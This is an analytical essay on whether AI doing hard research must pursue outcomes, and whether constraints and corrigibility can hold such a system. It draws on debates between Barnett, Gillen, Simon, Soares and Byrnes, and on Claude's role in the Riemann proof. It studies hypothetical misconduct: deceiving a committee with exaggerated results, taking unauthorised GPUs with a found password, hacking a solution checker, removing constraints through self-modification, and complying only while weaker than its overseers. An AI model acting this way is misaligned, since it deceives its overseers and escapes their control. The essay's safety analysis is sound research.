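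Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about its feelings or internal workings. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals. Long projects in a complicated world keep running into surprises, and a system that switched to a different target after each one would rarely reach its original target.

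A reviewer of Soares's essay pointed out that when a model doesn't try hard to achieve long-term goals on its own, someone worried about catastrophe may be relieved, but an investor who wants an AI that can found and run companies may be disappointed. If the investor's engineers fix this, they remove the other person's reason for relief. The reviewer still thought the essay was unclear about what it was arguing against, and complained that it left out the main reasons for hope.

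Soares himself calls the connection almost tautological, and it risks the same circularity as Barnett and Gillen's threshold for being consequentialist enough. His more substantial claim is that the ability to get around obstacles will carry over to new ones, including people who try to switch the system off. Like Barnett and Gillen, he infers from past obstacles to future ones, but his inference is less secure because a person trying to switch the system off may have little in common with a failed experiment.

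He also argues that a system may pursue a different outcome from the one its makers trained it for. His example is human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who want good meals and admiring friends, and who invented birth control.

How strongly hard research requires pursuing outcomes depends on the world in which the system works. *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes caring about outcomes as inseparable from steering the future into a narrow band, such as one in which a cancer cure is printed on a particular piece of paper, but only if the world is large and surprising enough. A system that works entirely within a formal problem might not meet that condition.

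### Ability and inclination

Barnett and Gillen move from what a research AI is capable of to how it will behave. This step needs an argument, because an AI may not do everything it is capable of, just as a locksmith can open his neighbours' front doors but doesn't break in.

In the online discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar objection to Soares's argument. He said that a system might be very good at saying which action would produce the most of X without wanting X, and might answer just as well if asked about Y. Another participant distinguished between being able to pursue goals and having one. Searching for the best way to reach a goal can be a useful subroutine without governing everything the system does, just as a person can work hard for six months on organising a wedding without her whole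 life serving that goal.

One reply is that in a complicated world, nobody can simply ask for a plan and then carry it out. A participant quoted an earlier comment in which Soares imagined writing a full plan in advance for a series of biological experiments. The plan would have to branch at every possible result, and its author would have to work out how each one would change our understanding of the biology, including those that never occur. This is the same problem as with the 10^20 stored answers. It is far more practical to have something that reasons about the actual results as they come in.

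But other participants pointed out that one can ask for the best next action after every result. Suppose a laboratory writes a simple program that reports each result to a language model, asks what to do next to cure the disease, and carries out the answer. The model only answers questions, and would answer different ones if the laboratory changed the program. Yet together the program and the model keep finding ways towards a cure. One participant observed that whether we see anything that looks like wanting depends on whether we consider the model alone or the whole system.

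Christiano argued that if the whole system wants a cure only because its instructions mention one, people can change what it wants by changing the instructions. Arguments that AI is dangerous concern wants that people can't control or test, so he considered it a sleight of hand to move from the first kind of want to the second. A defender of Soares answered that we should first agree that the system has wants, and then ask separately how well people will be able to see and change them.

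This division seems sensible, but it means that Barnett and Gillen's argument supports a weaker claim than their conclusion suggests. While a system is succeeding at a hard task, it will, as a whole, be well described as pursuing the outcome, since otherwise it would probably have failed. It doesn't follow that the system will pursue anything once the task is over, or that the goal is the model's own rather than one given in its instructions. Those claims would have to rest on how developers train AI rather than on what research requires.

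Christiano expects more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, because he thinks a system that earns high reward in many different settings will probably want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. On his account, this tendency grows with general competence, and long tasks have no special role. If he is right, researchers could observe it in systems that have never attempted a large research project.

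What would settle the disagreement is less clear. One participant asked for predictions and gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels as good as a typical published one. To pass the test, the AI's novels had to be preferred at least half the time to a novel picked at random from an American bookshop, by judges who didn't know who wrote them. The participant expected AI to manage this without goals that carried over from one situation to another. Others replied that the disagreement was about whether such an AI would still be a mere tool, and that nobody had explained how to measure that.

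### Many local habits

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a machine that follows a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". By following them, it might reliably tidy a house or run somebody's social media account. She calls such a machine a weak pseudo-agent, because it makes an outcome much more likely without behaving much like a maximiser of any particular utility function.

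Grace's machine, which tidies a house by habit, is not a counterexample to Barnett and Gillen's argument that hard research requires pursuing outcomes. A house presents mostly familiar obstacles, while their argument is about work that presents many unfamiliar ones. Grace concedes that we shouldn't expect her machine to find strange new routes to its outcome, or to seek the outcome reliably in novel circumstances, because no process aimed at the outcome is producing its behaviour.

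The objection has more force if the habits can be general. "When a measurement looks impossible, check the instrument" and "when you are stuck, try a simpler case" can help with new problems, and scientists teach such habits to their students. A system with several thousand of them might make a lot of progress. But the habits will sometimes conflict, and each will sometimes fail. A researcher who has simplified her problem three times and learned nothing has to decide whether to simplify it again, and it is hard to see how she could decide sensibly without some idea of what she is trying to find out.

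Grace also points out that goal-directedness varies widely. An ordinary thermostat has little of it, a thermostat that also controls the windows has more, and a system that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit has far more. She imagines AI systems in between that make strategic plans to keep a supermarket chain profitable but never try to manipulate everybody's brains with nanotechnology, because their makers designed them to behave differently. Many customers might prefer such systems, she notes, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

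Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that they disappear if the argument for risk is stated slightly differently. Restating the argument does help here, because Grace mainly targets the idea that advanced AI will resemble a utility maximiser, and Barnett and Gillen don't need that idea. The remaining dispute is about how far along her range a research system has to be. Good habits might be nearly enough to produce the next variant of a known drug. But to cure a disease whose mechanism nobody understands, a system would probably have to look for routes its makers had never considered, so they could hardly have given it a habit for each one.

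### Science as the work of communities

Grace argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries, not because each of them is clever. No individual scientist built modern microbiology, for example. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an American of average intelligence can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and much work remained even after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it.

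Grace uses this to question whether an AI slightly smarter than a person could quickly overpower humanity. It is also a problem for the claim about consequentialism, because if science is the work of communities, the fact that humans have done it doesn't show that it requires a planner who keeps the final outcome in view.

Members of these communities do pursue outcomes, though usually smaller ones. Hodgkin and Huxley wanted to find out how nerves produce signals, and they kept developing new techniques until they could. A laboratory where nobody persisted with a question after the first failed experiment would probably contribute little to any larger project.

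A group can also pursue an outcome that most of its members aren't pursuing. Many people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build a bomb, but the project as a whole kept finding ways to build one. In a passage that a commenter quoted in the discussion of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Grace says that large organisations definitely act in a goal-directed way, although we understand their goals only vaguely and don't assume that they are coherent. Barnett and Gillen's claim is about behaviour, so it can apply to a large group of AI systems as easily as to one. The objection shows that research doesn't need a single planner, but not that it can be done without pursuing outcomes. It also raises the possibility of dividing research among systems that are each quite limited.

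Microbiology is a harder case, because for most of its history there was no project and nobody in charge. People investigated whatever seemed interesting or useful, others built on the results that held up, and together they produced a science that none of them had aimed at. This process is an alternative to pursuing a large outcome, but it took centuries and nobody could have predicted what it would produce, so someone who wants a cure for a particular cancer within a few years can't rely on it.

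### True beliefs instead of goals

In a later review of the report, Gillen stands by its arguments but says he would now present this one differently. He prefers to start with the claim that certain tasks require true beliefs about the world, rather than certain kinds of goals. He thinks the two versions are ultimately the same, but has found that people read too much into what he says about goals. He also thinks he and Barnett tried too hard to persuade readers who doubted that trained AIs have goals at all.

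The new starting point is easier to accept because an AI can't reliably design drugs for a disease if it is wrong about how the disease works, whatever its motives. But the two versions are not obviously equivalent. A system can have true beliefs without pursuing anything, as in Shah's example of a system that predicts the world accurately but never uses its predictions.

Gillen's argument from beliefs to goals also relies on the claim that in original research, nobody can give the AI the beliefs it needs. The AI has to choose experiments, notice which of its ideas are wrong and keep going until it has an answer. This already amounts to pursuing an outcome, because the AI chooses its actions for what they will help it learn. But the outcome may be narrow. For example, an AI could be extremely persistent in investigating how a tumour spreads without doing anything to help cure patients.

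## Whether the outcomes pursued lie in the real world or inside the problem

A chess program pursues checkmate and gets past defences that nobody prepared it for, but it does nothing to stop its owner from switching off the computer, because the outcome it pursues lies inside the game. If an AI scientist likewise pursued only outcomes inside its problems, it would have no reason to acquire money or resist its operators, even if Barnett and Gillen are right that hard research requires pursuing outcomes.

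### The chess objection

A commenter called Simon raised this objection in the online discussion of Barnett and Gillen's report. He agreed that an AI trying to bring about a future effect in the real world is dangerous unless its makers take special precautions, which they probably wouldn't take by default and might find very difficult. But he thought scientific research was more like chess, and that an AI could learn to produce good scientific ideas without choosing them for their effects on the world. He considered an AI that can build a fusion rocket dangerous, but probably not one that only designs a rocket from general principles.

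Suppose an AI has to recommend one of two rocket designs to a committee. If built, design A would work with probability 0.9 and design B with probability 0.8. The committee finds B more familiar, so it would approve B with probability 0.9 but A with only 0.5. The AI could raise A's chance of approval to 0.95 by exaggerating A's test results.

| What the AI does | Chance that the design works if somebody builds it | Chance of a working rocket |
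|---|---|---|
| Recommends A honestly | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Recommends B honestly | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Recommends A and exaggerates | 0.9 | 0.86 |

An AI that only evaluates which design would work best recommends A and gains nothing by exaggerating. An AI that is trying to get a working rocket built does best by deceiving the committee. Both need to know a lot about metals and engines, but only the second chooses its output based on the effects that output will have. Simon and Gillen agreed that an AI has to choose in this way to be dangerous in itself, leaving aside people who misuse its work.

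Simon limited the objection to cases where the AI's makers judge its work by standards that don't depend on what happens afterwards. If they reward it whenever the committee approves a design, they are training it to influence committees.

### Why science might not stay inside its problem

Barnett, who replied first, agreed that the danger comes from pursuing effects in the real world, but thought it would be extremely hard to keep a scientific AI from doing so, because science involves taking measurements, running experiments and revising ideas. He doubted that existing simulations were good enough for designing a fusion rocket, so the AI would have to interact with the world just to build a better one. He thought alignment research would also require interacting with the world, since it involves working out vague concepts with people and dealing with the practical problems of large training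 runs. He was less sure about mathematics, where it might be possible to make an AI that knew only mathematics and pursued only mathematical objectives.

He also argued that no formula can measure "scientific value." People judge a piece of research by whether it helps with the rest of their project and whether they find it convincing. To do well by their standards, an AI has to understand these people and what they want. Barnett claimed only that such an AI couldn't do its work well while thinking about nothing outside the problem, not that it would end up pursuing their approval.

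Finally, he argued that goals can extend beyond the setting in which they arose. If people discovered that they were living in a simulation, they could easily form goals about the world outside it, such as making sure nobody switched the simulation off. Barnett thought chess programs don't form such goals because they are too stupid. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet, so it has information about the world outside its task. Even mathematics textbooks contain examples and analogies from ordinary life.

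Simon accepted that an AI doing every part of science, including the experiments, would be dangerous, but thought an assistant that only came up with theories, while people did the laboratory work, might not be. He saw no reason why knowing about the world should lead an AI to form goals about it. He argued that a program trained only to win at chess, however large, would never consider anything outside the game, because training would select against using computation that could have gone into finding better moves.

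He made an exception for an AI that modifies itself. If it had even a slight tendency to pursue some real-world goal, that tendency would lead it to make itself pursue the goal more strongly. Tendencies that weren't aimed at the world wouldn't lead the AI to preserve them, and they might disappear as it rewrote itself.

Simon's argument about wasted computation is convincing for a program trained only on chess, but weaker for a language model, whose training has already rewarded it for modelling people and events. Barnett's argument also has a gap, because a historian can know a great deal about elections without trying to influence one. Knowledge of the world lets an AI choose outputs for their effects, but does not by itself cause it to do so.

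### Planning in a hypothetical world

Gillen then asked which features of a chess program Simon expected a scientific AI to share. He thought current chess programs were safe mainly because their makers can easily specify the legal moves and confine the search to them, and because modelling anything except the board gives a program no advantage. He also asked how an AI could judge the value of knowledge without considering its uses. He said that he and Barnett were not calling a safe scientific AI logically impossible.

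Simon replied that he expected safety to be the default, not just a logical possibility, for problems whose solutions don't depend on the effects of the AI's output. Predicting the future of the world and choosing outputs to influence it is a complicated way to solve such a problem, and he expected training to produce something simpler.

Gillen granted that such problems exist, such as chess and formal proof, where people can write down exactly what counts as a solution. But he denied that this was true of the useful tasks he and Barnett had in mind. An AI designing a fusion rocket has to avoid designs that would fail because the metal is weak once manufactured into the required shape. An AI's makers can define a cure for cancer only by what happens to patients, who should end up alive, healthy and not traumatised. Gillen allowed that there might be another definition of success, but the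 makers don't know it, and he expected it to be complicated.

He then suggested a possible loophole. The AI could plan within a hypothetical world, looking for a design that imaginary people could build and that would work in an imaginary universe. That universe would have to be similar enough to ours to show whether the rocket would explode, but different enough that an AI with bad goals in that universe wouldn't act coherently on them in ours. Simon said this was more or less what he meant, at least for engineering, and added that the imaginary world shouldn't be too realistic. For example, a simulation for designing a fusion reactor probably shouldn't include details of the politics that might block its construction.

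The hypothetical world is a good answer to Gillen's point about the metal, because good design requires predicting consequences but not wanting them to occur. An AI can work out that a part would crack without caring whether anybody ever makes it. The AI in the committee example already reasons this way when it considers which design would work if somebody built it.

Gillen and Simon still disagreed about simplicity. Gillen couldn't see why planning in an imaginary world should be simpler than planning in the real one, since both would need about the same length of program and about the same amount of computation. Simon answered that he was instead comparing solving a problem alone with solving it and also considering the effects of the AI's output. He said the first is simpler when the problem doesn't depend on those effects.

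Both claims can be true. To compare the rocket designs, an AI needs to estimate the chance that each would work. To get a working rocket built, it also needs to estimate how the committee will respond, and this extra work supports Simon's claim. But if the imaginary world contains a committee as complicated as the real one, the AI has just as much work to do there, which supports Gillen's.

In his final reply, Gillen argued that the amount of computation required mattered much less than generalisation, because a useful AI has to cope with obstacles nobody foresaw. He described the AI in Simon's chess analogy as a consequentialist "a little detached from reality", whose fixed picture of the world kept it from learning or considering new obstacles. If the imaginary world contains no suppliers, for instance, the AI can't help when the steel supplier goes bankrupt. People could deal with the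 supplier themselves or add a simplified supplier to the imaginary world, but each repair takes their time and makes the imaginary world more like the real one.

Another commenter thought the answer depended on how good the design had to be. If a moderately competent team could follow the AI's instructions and launch a fusion rocket on the first attempt, he said, the AI would already have every ability it needed to be dangerous. He seems right about its abilities, since it would have to foresee the engineers' mistakes and misunderstandings. But it could do this while treating the engineers as imaginary. Its safety would then depend on its treating them that way, because it would no longer be ignorant of people.

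By the end, Simon and Gillen agreed about chess and formal proof, and Simon had conceded to Barnett that an AI running its own experiments would pursue effects in the world. They had not settled whether people could specify a problem like curing cancer without referring to the actual future, or whether an AI trained on such a problem would learn to plan only in a hypothetical world. Gillen's point about specification seems stronger for cancer than for rockets, because engineers can calculate much of a rocket's behavior, but nobody can yet calculate how a new drug will affect a patient.

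### The Riemann hypothesis as evidence

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 bears on the point on which Simon and Gillen agreed. A later commenter took it as evidence that Barnett and Gillen were wrong to treat novel science as the source of danger. Barnett and Gillen had counted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as large-scale novel science, and AI had now helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while, as far as anyone could tell, behaving well and attempting nothing like a takeover.

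Gillen had already exempted formal proof, so he could reply that he would expect an AI to produce a proof without dangerous behavior. He made the exemption long before the result, so it is more than an excuse. But it is hard to reconcile with the report's own list, which includes Fermat's Last Theorem. If proofs are exempt, the theorem should not have been on the list, and the argument for danger covers only research whose success people cannot define formally.

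Lean shows how complete a formal definition can be. Its kernel, a small part of the software, checks each step of a proof against basic logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how it will be used. People still have to make sure the stated theorem is the one they care about, because Lean cannot check whether a statement is really the Riemann hypothesis.

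Even here, producing a valid proof is different from making a computer report one. A bug in the checker, or malicious code in the file, could make the computer report a valid proof when there isn't one. The Lean and Mathlib communities guarded against both. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy, isolated from any harmful code in the original files. These precautions make a false report very unlikely in this case. But an AI trained on a checker's verdicts is rewarded for favourable verdicts, and could learn to pursue those instead of valid proofs.

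An AI with a formal target may still act in the real world to reach it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to help with the task. Barnett had similarly told Simon that an AI could take real-world actions in order to run certain computations. A chess program plays with whatever time and hardware its owner provides. But an AI that works on a proof for weeks, and can look for more computers when it runs short, has to decide what to do in the real world even though its problem is purely mathematical.

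Nobody has reported that Claude did anything of this kind while working on the Riemann hypothesis, although AI agents have acted outside their assigned tasks in other settings. But there is little public evidence. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge hasn't disclosed his prompts or how much computing power he used, though it says Claude clearly wasn't working autonomously.

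thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length from a note in which Alpöge gives some more detail about how he steered the work. He was trying to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he writes that he "guided us to the right situation" for doing so.

The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a statement similar to the Riemann Hypothesis, for a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. His proof used a technique from calculus that the whole numbers don't allow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations linked in a chain, and that Claude calculated the length it needed. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would need about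 a thousand links. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such surprises, and says he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. If that is a fair description, Alpöge chose the direction and Claude overcame many of the obstacles. The case is then good evidence that an AI can do extremely difficult mathematics under human direction without visibly seeking power, but much weaker evidence about how an AI that chooses its own direction would behave.

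Claude worked more independently when it translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean than it did in the Riemann work. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents ran largely autonomously for eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem, which was enough to define success for the whole project. However, mathematicians already had a proof, and the agents built on earlier work to formalise it. They didn't have to discover why the theorem was true, so their work wasn't original in the way the Riemann work was.

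According to Anthropic, Claude had also tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It improved a related result instead, offered to write up its findings as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Bostrom's imaginary AI would have responded to failure by acquiring more computers. Claude responded much more like a sensible research student, although this is one episode, reported by the company that makes Claude.

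These cases give some support to Simon's view that knowing about the world needn't lead to goals about it. Unlike a chess program, Claude knows that computers exist and that people can switch them off. If such knowledge were enough to make an AI seek power while doing mathematics, that behaviour might have appeared by now. But these cases don't rule out real-world goals that Claude had no opportunity to pursue, or no occasion to reveal while doing mathematics. Barnett and Gillen also expect a misaligned AI to comply with its overseers as long as it would lose a confrontation with them.

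An AI that keeps finding ways towards a proof is pursuing an outcome, even if that outcome is only a valid argument in a file. The proof example therefore does not count against the claim that hard research requires pursuing outcomes. It does challenge the further inference that an AI is dangerous because it pursues an outcome.

### Proof and understanding

Mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the Riemann proof, told Hindustan Times that they knew it was correct but didn't know what it was. Other mathematicians wanted to know whether Claude had invented new concepts or combined existing ones on an enormous scale. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it was too early to tell.

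A proof doesn't have to be explanatory, or even short, to pass Lean. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team compressed the 17 million lines to about 76,000. Business Standard reported that Alpöge himself called the code "full of garbage". He also said that his widely repeated claim to have a 250,000-page written version was a joke.

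Barnett's point about human judgement therefore applies even in mathematics. Unlike a proof, which can be valid even if nobody reads it, an explanation succeeds only if it helps somebody understand. To write good explanations, an AI would have to predict what its readers knew and where they would get lost. It could do this for an imaginary reader, as a textbook author does. But if its developers rewarded it whenever real readers said they were convinced, it might learn to persuade them rather than explain.

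### Prediction and laboratory work

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, does useful science without anything like a formal proof. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that make up the protein's chain. Its developers trained it on structures that laboratories had already determined. Whether a prediction is correct depends on the real world, but the prediction doesn't change how the protein folds, so influencing the world wouldn't make AlphaFold's predictions more accurate.

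This is close to what Simon meant when he said that an AI could learn the direct relationship between data and solutions. It also shows that Gillen's choice between formal problems and problems defined by their effects is too narrow, because a scientific answer can be about the world without being an attempt to change it. Some researchers hope to build scientific AI entirely from predictors like this, with no goals of their own.

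But AlphaFold only predicts structures. People still have to decide which protein matters for a disease, notice when a sample has spoiled, and devise experiments to find out what an unfamiliar protein does. AlphaFold also depends on decades of work by people who did all of those things. The overall project of understanding proteins therefore involved a lot of outcome-seeking in the real world, even though AlphaFold did none of it.

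When a discovery does involve laboratory work, it can be hard to judge how much of the outcome-seeking the AI did. For example, an AI might help discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things, after a university group has studied the system for several years and given the AI its findings.

People would then have done much of the work before the AI contributed, and the AI's role would resemble that of Simon's assistant, who thinks about data that others collected. The discovery would be stronger evidence about Barnett and Gillen's claim if the AI had chosen the experiments, dealt with the ones that failed and decided what to try next. We can't tell from a useful answer how much of that the AI did, so we couldn't conclude from the discovery alone whether autonomous laboratory science is safe or dangerous.

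### From formal proof to engineering

Scientific work varies in how much its success depends on what actually happens after the AI acts.

| Kind of work | What decides whether the AI succeeds | Where real-world effects come in |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The rules of logic | Only in getting computing power and running the checker |
| Prediction from existing data | Facts that the prediction doesn't change | In collecting the data and choosing the question |
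| Design in simulation | What the simulated world does | In making the simulation accurate |
| Experiment | What nature does in response | In every measurement |
| Engineering | Whether the finished thing works and keeps working | Throughout |

The comparison with chess is strongest for formal proof. The same methods may work wherever a computer can test the answer, which includes much of programming. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects them to generalise, and thezvi quotes his warning that making AI better at making AI is one of the things people can test. But Understanding AI considers the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. If so, we can't infer much from the Riemann proof about how AI will behave in a laboratory, because AI may not yet be able to do laboratory work.

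Simulation lets an AI try out designs without affecting the real world, but errors in the simulation become more serious as the search gets larger. Suppose an AI tests a thousand designs, of which only ten would work. The simulation passes all ten, but it also passes 2 per cent of the other 990, which is about twenty designs. Only about a third of the designs that pass will work, so somebody has to build and test some of those that pass, then use the results to correct the simulation.

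An AI could help to choose those tests while still reasoning hypothetically, by identifying which measurement would be most informative if somebody made it, without caring whether anybody does. This seems feasible for a slow project with expensive experiments, where people have time to consider each suggestion and make the measurements themselves. It would be much harder to maintain if the work were sped up thirtyfold.

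Once the AI runs the experiments itself, the power supply, the budget and the people who control access to the laboratory all affect whether it succeeds. In engineering, the AI may also have to keep the finished product working for years. An AI that manages a fusion plant has to respond to worn parts, late deliveries and new regulations, and it has to take into account that real people might shut the plant down.

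## Whether constraints can hold an outcome-seeking researcher

An AI that pursues outcomes in the real world might still be safe if it followed rules about how it pursued them. Barnett and Gillen accept that a powerful AI may have such constraints but doubt the constraints would hold. An AI that can do original research is good at getting around obstacles, and a rule that blocks the quickest route to a result is an obstacle.

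Suppose a laboratory gives an AI agent a six-month machine-learning project and a fixed share of its GPUs. In the fourth month, the agent needs to run an experiment that would take eight weeks on its share. It then finds a server full of idle GPUs that it has no permission to use, and a password in a shared folder that would give it access. With those GPUs, it could finish the experiment in a week. Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss an agent with much the same opportunity in *Context dependent consequentialism*. The case is a useful test for every proposal about constraints.

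### Shallow and deep constraints

Barnett and Gillen call a constraint shallow if it is easy to state or build in but stops serving its purpose once something is searching for ways round it. For example, an AI that never says anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them, or by using a word in a technically correct sense that they won't recognise. A ban on actions that look like killing wouldn't hinder a determined murderer, so the law defines murder by outcome, intent and causation. Developers can close loopholes by making a rule very broad, but this makes the AI less useful.

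Loopholes matter more as the AI considers more options. Suppose a rule wrongly permits one harmful plan in a thousand. If an AI considers ten harmful plans, the rule has a 99 per cent chance of blocking them all. If it considers 10,000, the rule will permit about ten, and the AI will probably choose one of them if it is also the quickest way to the result. Barnett and Gillen therefore say that a constraint has to solve "an adversarial robustness problem", meaning it must work against a system that is in effect searching for loopholes. They don't say this is impossible.

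A deeper constraint covers the purpose of the rule. "Don't manipulate this person" excludes misleading truths as well as lies. But Barnett and Gillen think the most natural way to express such a constraint is in terms of outcomes, such as whether the conversation made the person's beliefs less accurate, or whether she would be upset if she knew what the AI knew.

An AI can pursue a good outcome by bad means. If its goal is for its supervisor to have accurate beliefs, it might lie to her once to keep her away from an unreliable colleague. But an AI can take consequences into account without making them its goal. A doctor who refuses to prescribe harmful drugs has to predict what each drug will do, but that rule doesn't require her to stop her patients from smoking. An AI could predict how each of its own statements would affect its supervisor's beliefs and reject the misleading ones. Constraints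 like this require a good understanding of consequences, but a capable researcher would have that anyway.

### Constraints outside the goal

Even a well-worded constraint may not become part of an AI's terminal goals. Barnett and Gillen distinguish constraints that do from those that form a kind of wrapper around an outcome-seeking core. They think the fear of heights is probably a wrapper in humans. Most people wouldn't choose to have it, and a woman whose dream job is on the fortieth floor will look for ways to overcome it. But if she values honesty, she won't look for a therapist to rid her of that value when it loses her a sale.

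Barnett and Gillen imagine people training an AI to make money legally and ethically. It tries to steal from bank accounts, and the training process penalises it. It might then learn to make money honestly, or it might keep the goal of making money and acquire a separate mechanism that rejects some actions resembling theft. Both versions would behave identically in training. Later, the second version might pay other people or AI systems to do the illegal work, or modify itself to remove the mechanism.

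Training can also produce good behaviour by giving an AI a false belief. Suppose an AI is learning to solve puzzles and could cheat by hacking the program that checks its solutions. If its trainers penalise cheating, it may come to treat cheating as forbidden, or to believe, wrongly, that hacking the checker doesn't work. In the second case it will behave well only until it discovers the truth. Similarly, the research agent might have left other people's machines alone because it thought the laboratory monitored every login, and might stop doing so once it learned from the security manual that this wasn't true.

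In the online discussion of the report, one reader called this account of outer constraints quite speculative. One of the authors replied that examples are very common, such as addictions, the urge to breathe in while holding one's breath, and a program attached to another to double-check its output. These examples show that outer constraints exist, but not how often training would produce them rather than constraints that are part of the goal. The report's argument relies on a weaker claim, that good behaviour in training is consistent with both kinds of constraint.

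### The chess engine and its bishops

Barnett and Gillen also imagine a chess engine like AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. A trained heuristic, or rule of thumb, guides the search towards promising moves. Suppose its makers also train it to keep its two bishops as far apart as possible, and this preference ends up in the heuristic. With little search, the engine mostly follows the heuristic. With more search, it may find that bringing the bishops together wins more games, and do so despite the preference.

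A simplified version of AlphaZero's search shows how this happens. The engine repeatedly examines whichever move has the highest score:

score = Q + P√N / (1 + n)

Q is the estimated chance of winning after the move, and P is how strongly the heuristic favours the move. N is the number of examinations the engine has made so far, and n is how many of those were of this move. The second term first directs the engine to moves the heuristic favours, but it shrinks as the engine keeps examining the same move. When time runs out, the engine plays the move it has examined most.

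Suppose there are only two moves. One keeps the bishops apart and wins 50 per cent of the time, and the other brings them together and wins 60 per cent. The heuristic gives them preferences of 0.99 and 0.01, and the engine assumes a 50 per cent chance of winning for any move it hasn't examined. The table gives approximate results.

| Total examinations | Spent on bishops apart | Spent on bishops together | Move played |
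|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | Apart |
| 200 | 140 | 60 | Apart |
| 1,000 | 310 | 690 | Together |
| 10,000 | 990 | 9,010 | Together |

If the makers tested the engine with only 50 examinations per move, it would follow the rule in this position every time. A faster computer wouldn't change the heuristic but would reduce its influence on the move. Barnett and Gillen add that the problem is worse if the engine keeps learning while in use, because it may then drop the preference from its heuristic to win more games.

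Whether the engine keeps to the rule depends on where the rule is in the program. If the makers delete the forbidden moves from the list of legal moves, the engine can't play them, however much it searches. If they instead deduct 20 percentage points from the estimated chance of winning whenever the bishops are together, the estimate for the second move falls to 40 per cent. More searching then makes the engine keep to the rule more reliably, but it will still break the rule when doing so improves its chances by more than 20 points.

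Programmers who write the search themselves can see whether a rule is only in the heuristic. Barnett and Gillen are concerned that this would be much harder to notice in an AI that has learned its own way of planning. The research agent might have learned to consider unapproved machines last. That would be enough to keep it from using them on short tasks, but on a six-month project it might search long enough to reach them.

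### Preferences about how things are done

Steven Byrnes argues in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) that an AI can have preferences both about the future and about other things, as people do. He expects powerful AI to care about the distant future and criticises those who think we could build it so that it never does. But he sees no reason why it should care only about the future.

He sketches an AI that makes paperclips but is corrigible, which means it doesn't try to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals. For each plan, it judges how well the plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control". It combines the two judgements to choose a plan. The second idea applies to the whole course of the plan, not just its result. If the AI only wanted humans to end up in control,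 it could seize power now and hand it back much later.

In the GPU case, suppose using the server without asking scores 0.95 for getting the result and 0.4 for keeping people in control, while asking for permission scores 0.7 and 0.95. If the agent weights the two scores equally, using the server averages about 0.68 and asking averages about 0.83, so it asks. If the result gets more than about 69 per cent of the weight, the agent uses the server. An agent that judged each plan by the lower of its two scores would ask, because 0.7 is higher than 0.4. Byrnes suggests a weighted average "or something more complicated", and that choice can change whether the agent asks.

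One objection is that the AI might modify itself to stop being corrigible, or build a successor that isn't. Byrnes answers that the AI would rate such a plan very badly for keeping humans in control, although it might still do these things by accident. Another objection is that the AI would be less capable than one with preferences only about the future. He concedes that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them. But he says his AI could still plan, invent things and do original research, since people with mixed preferences have invented rocket engines.

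One objection is that the AI's concepts may break down in unfamiliar situations. The AI might notice that a plan fits a concept only in some respects, and then rate the plan lower or ask a person. But Byrnes considers this an important and difficult open question.

The GPU case shows how easily it could go wrong. Borrowing idle chips for a week hardly looks like humans losing control, so the agent might give that plan 0.9 instead of 0.4. With equal weights, the plan would average about 0.93 and beat asking. Byrnes suggests that the AI might need several concepts, including "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended", which fits this case better. For his proposal to work, training would have to give the agent concepts that cover minor breaches as well as seizures of power. It would also have to make those concepts part of how the agent judges plans, so that they don't lose influence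 as it searches more.

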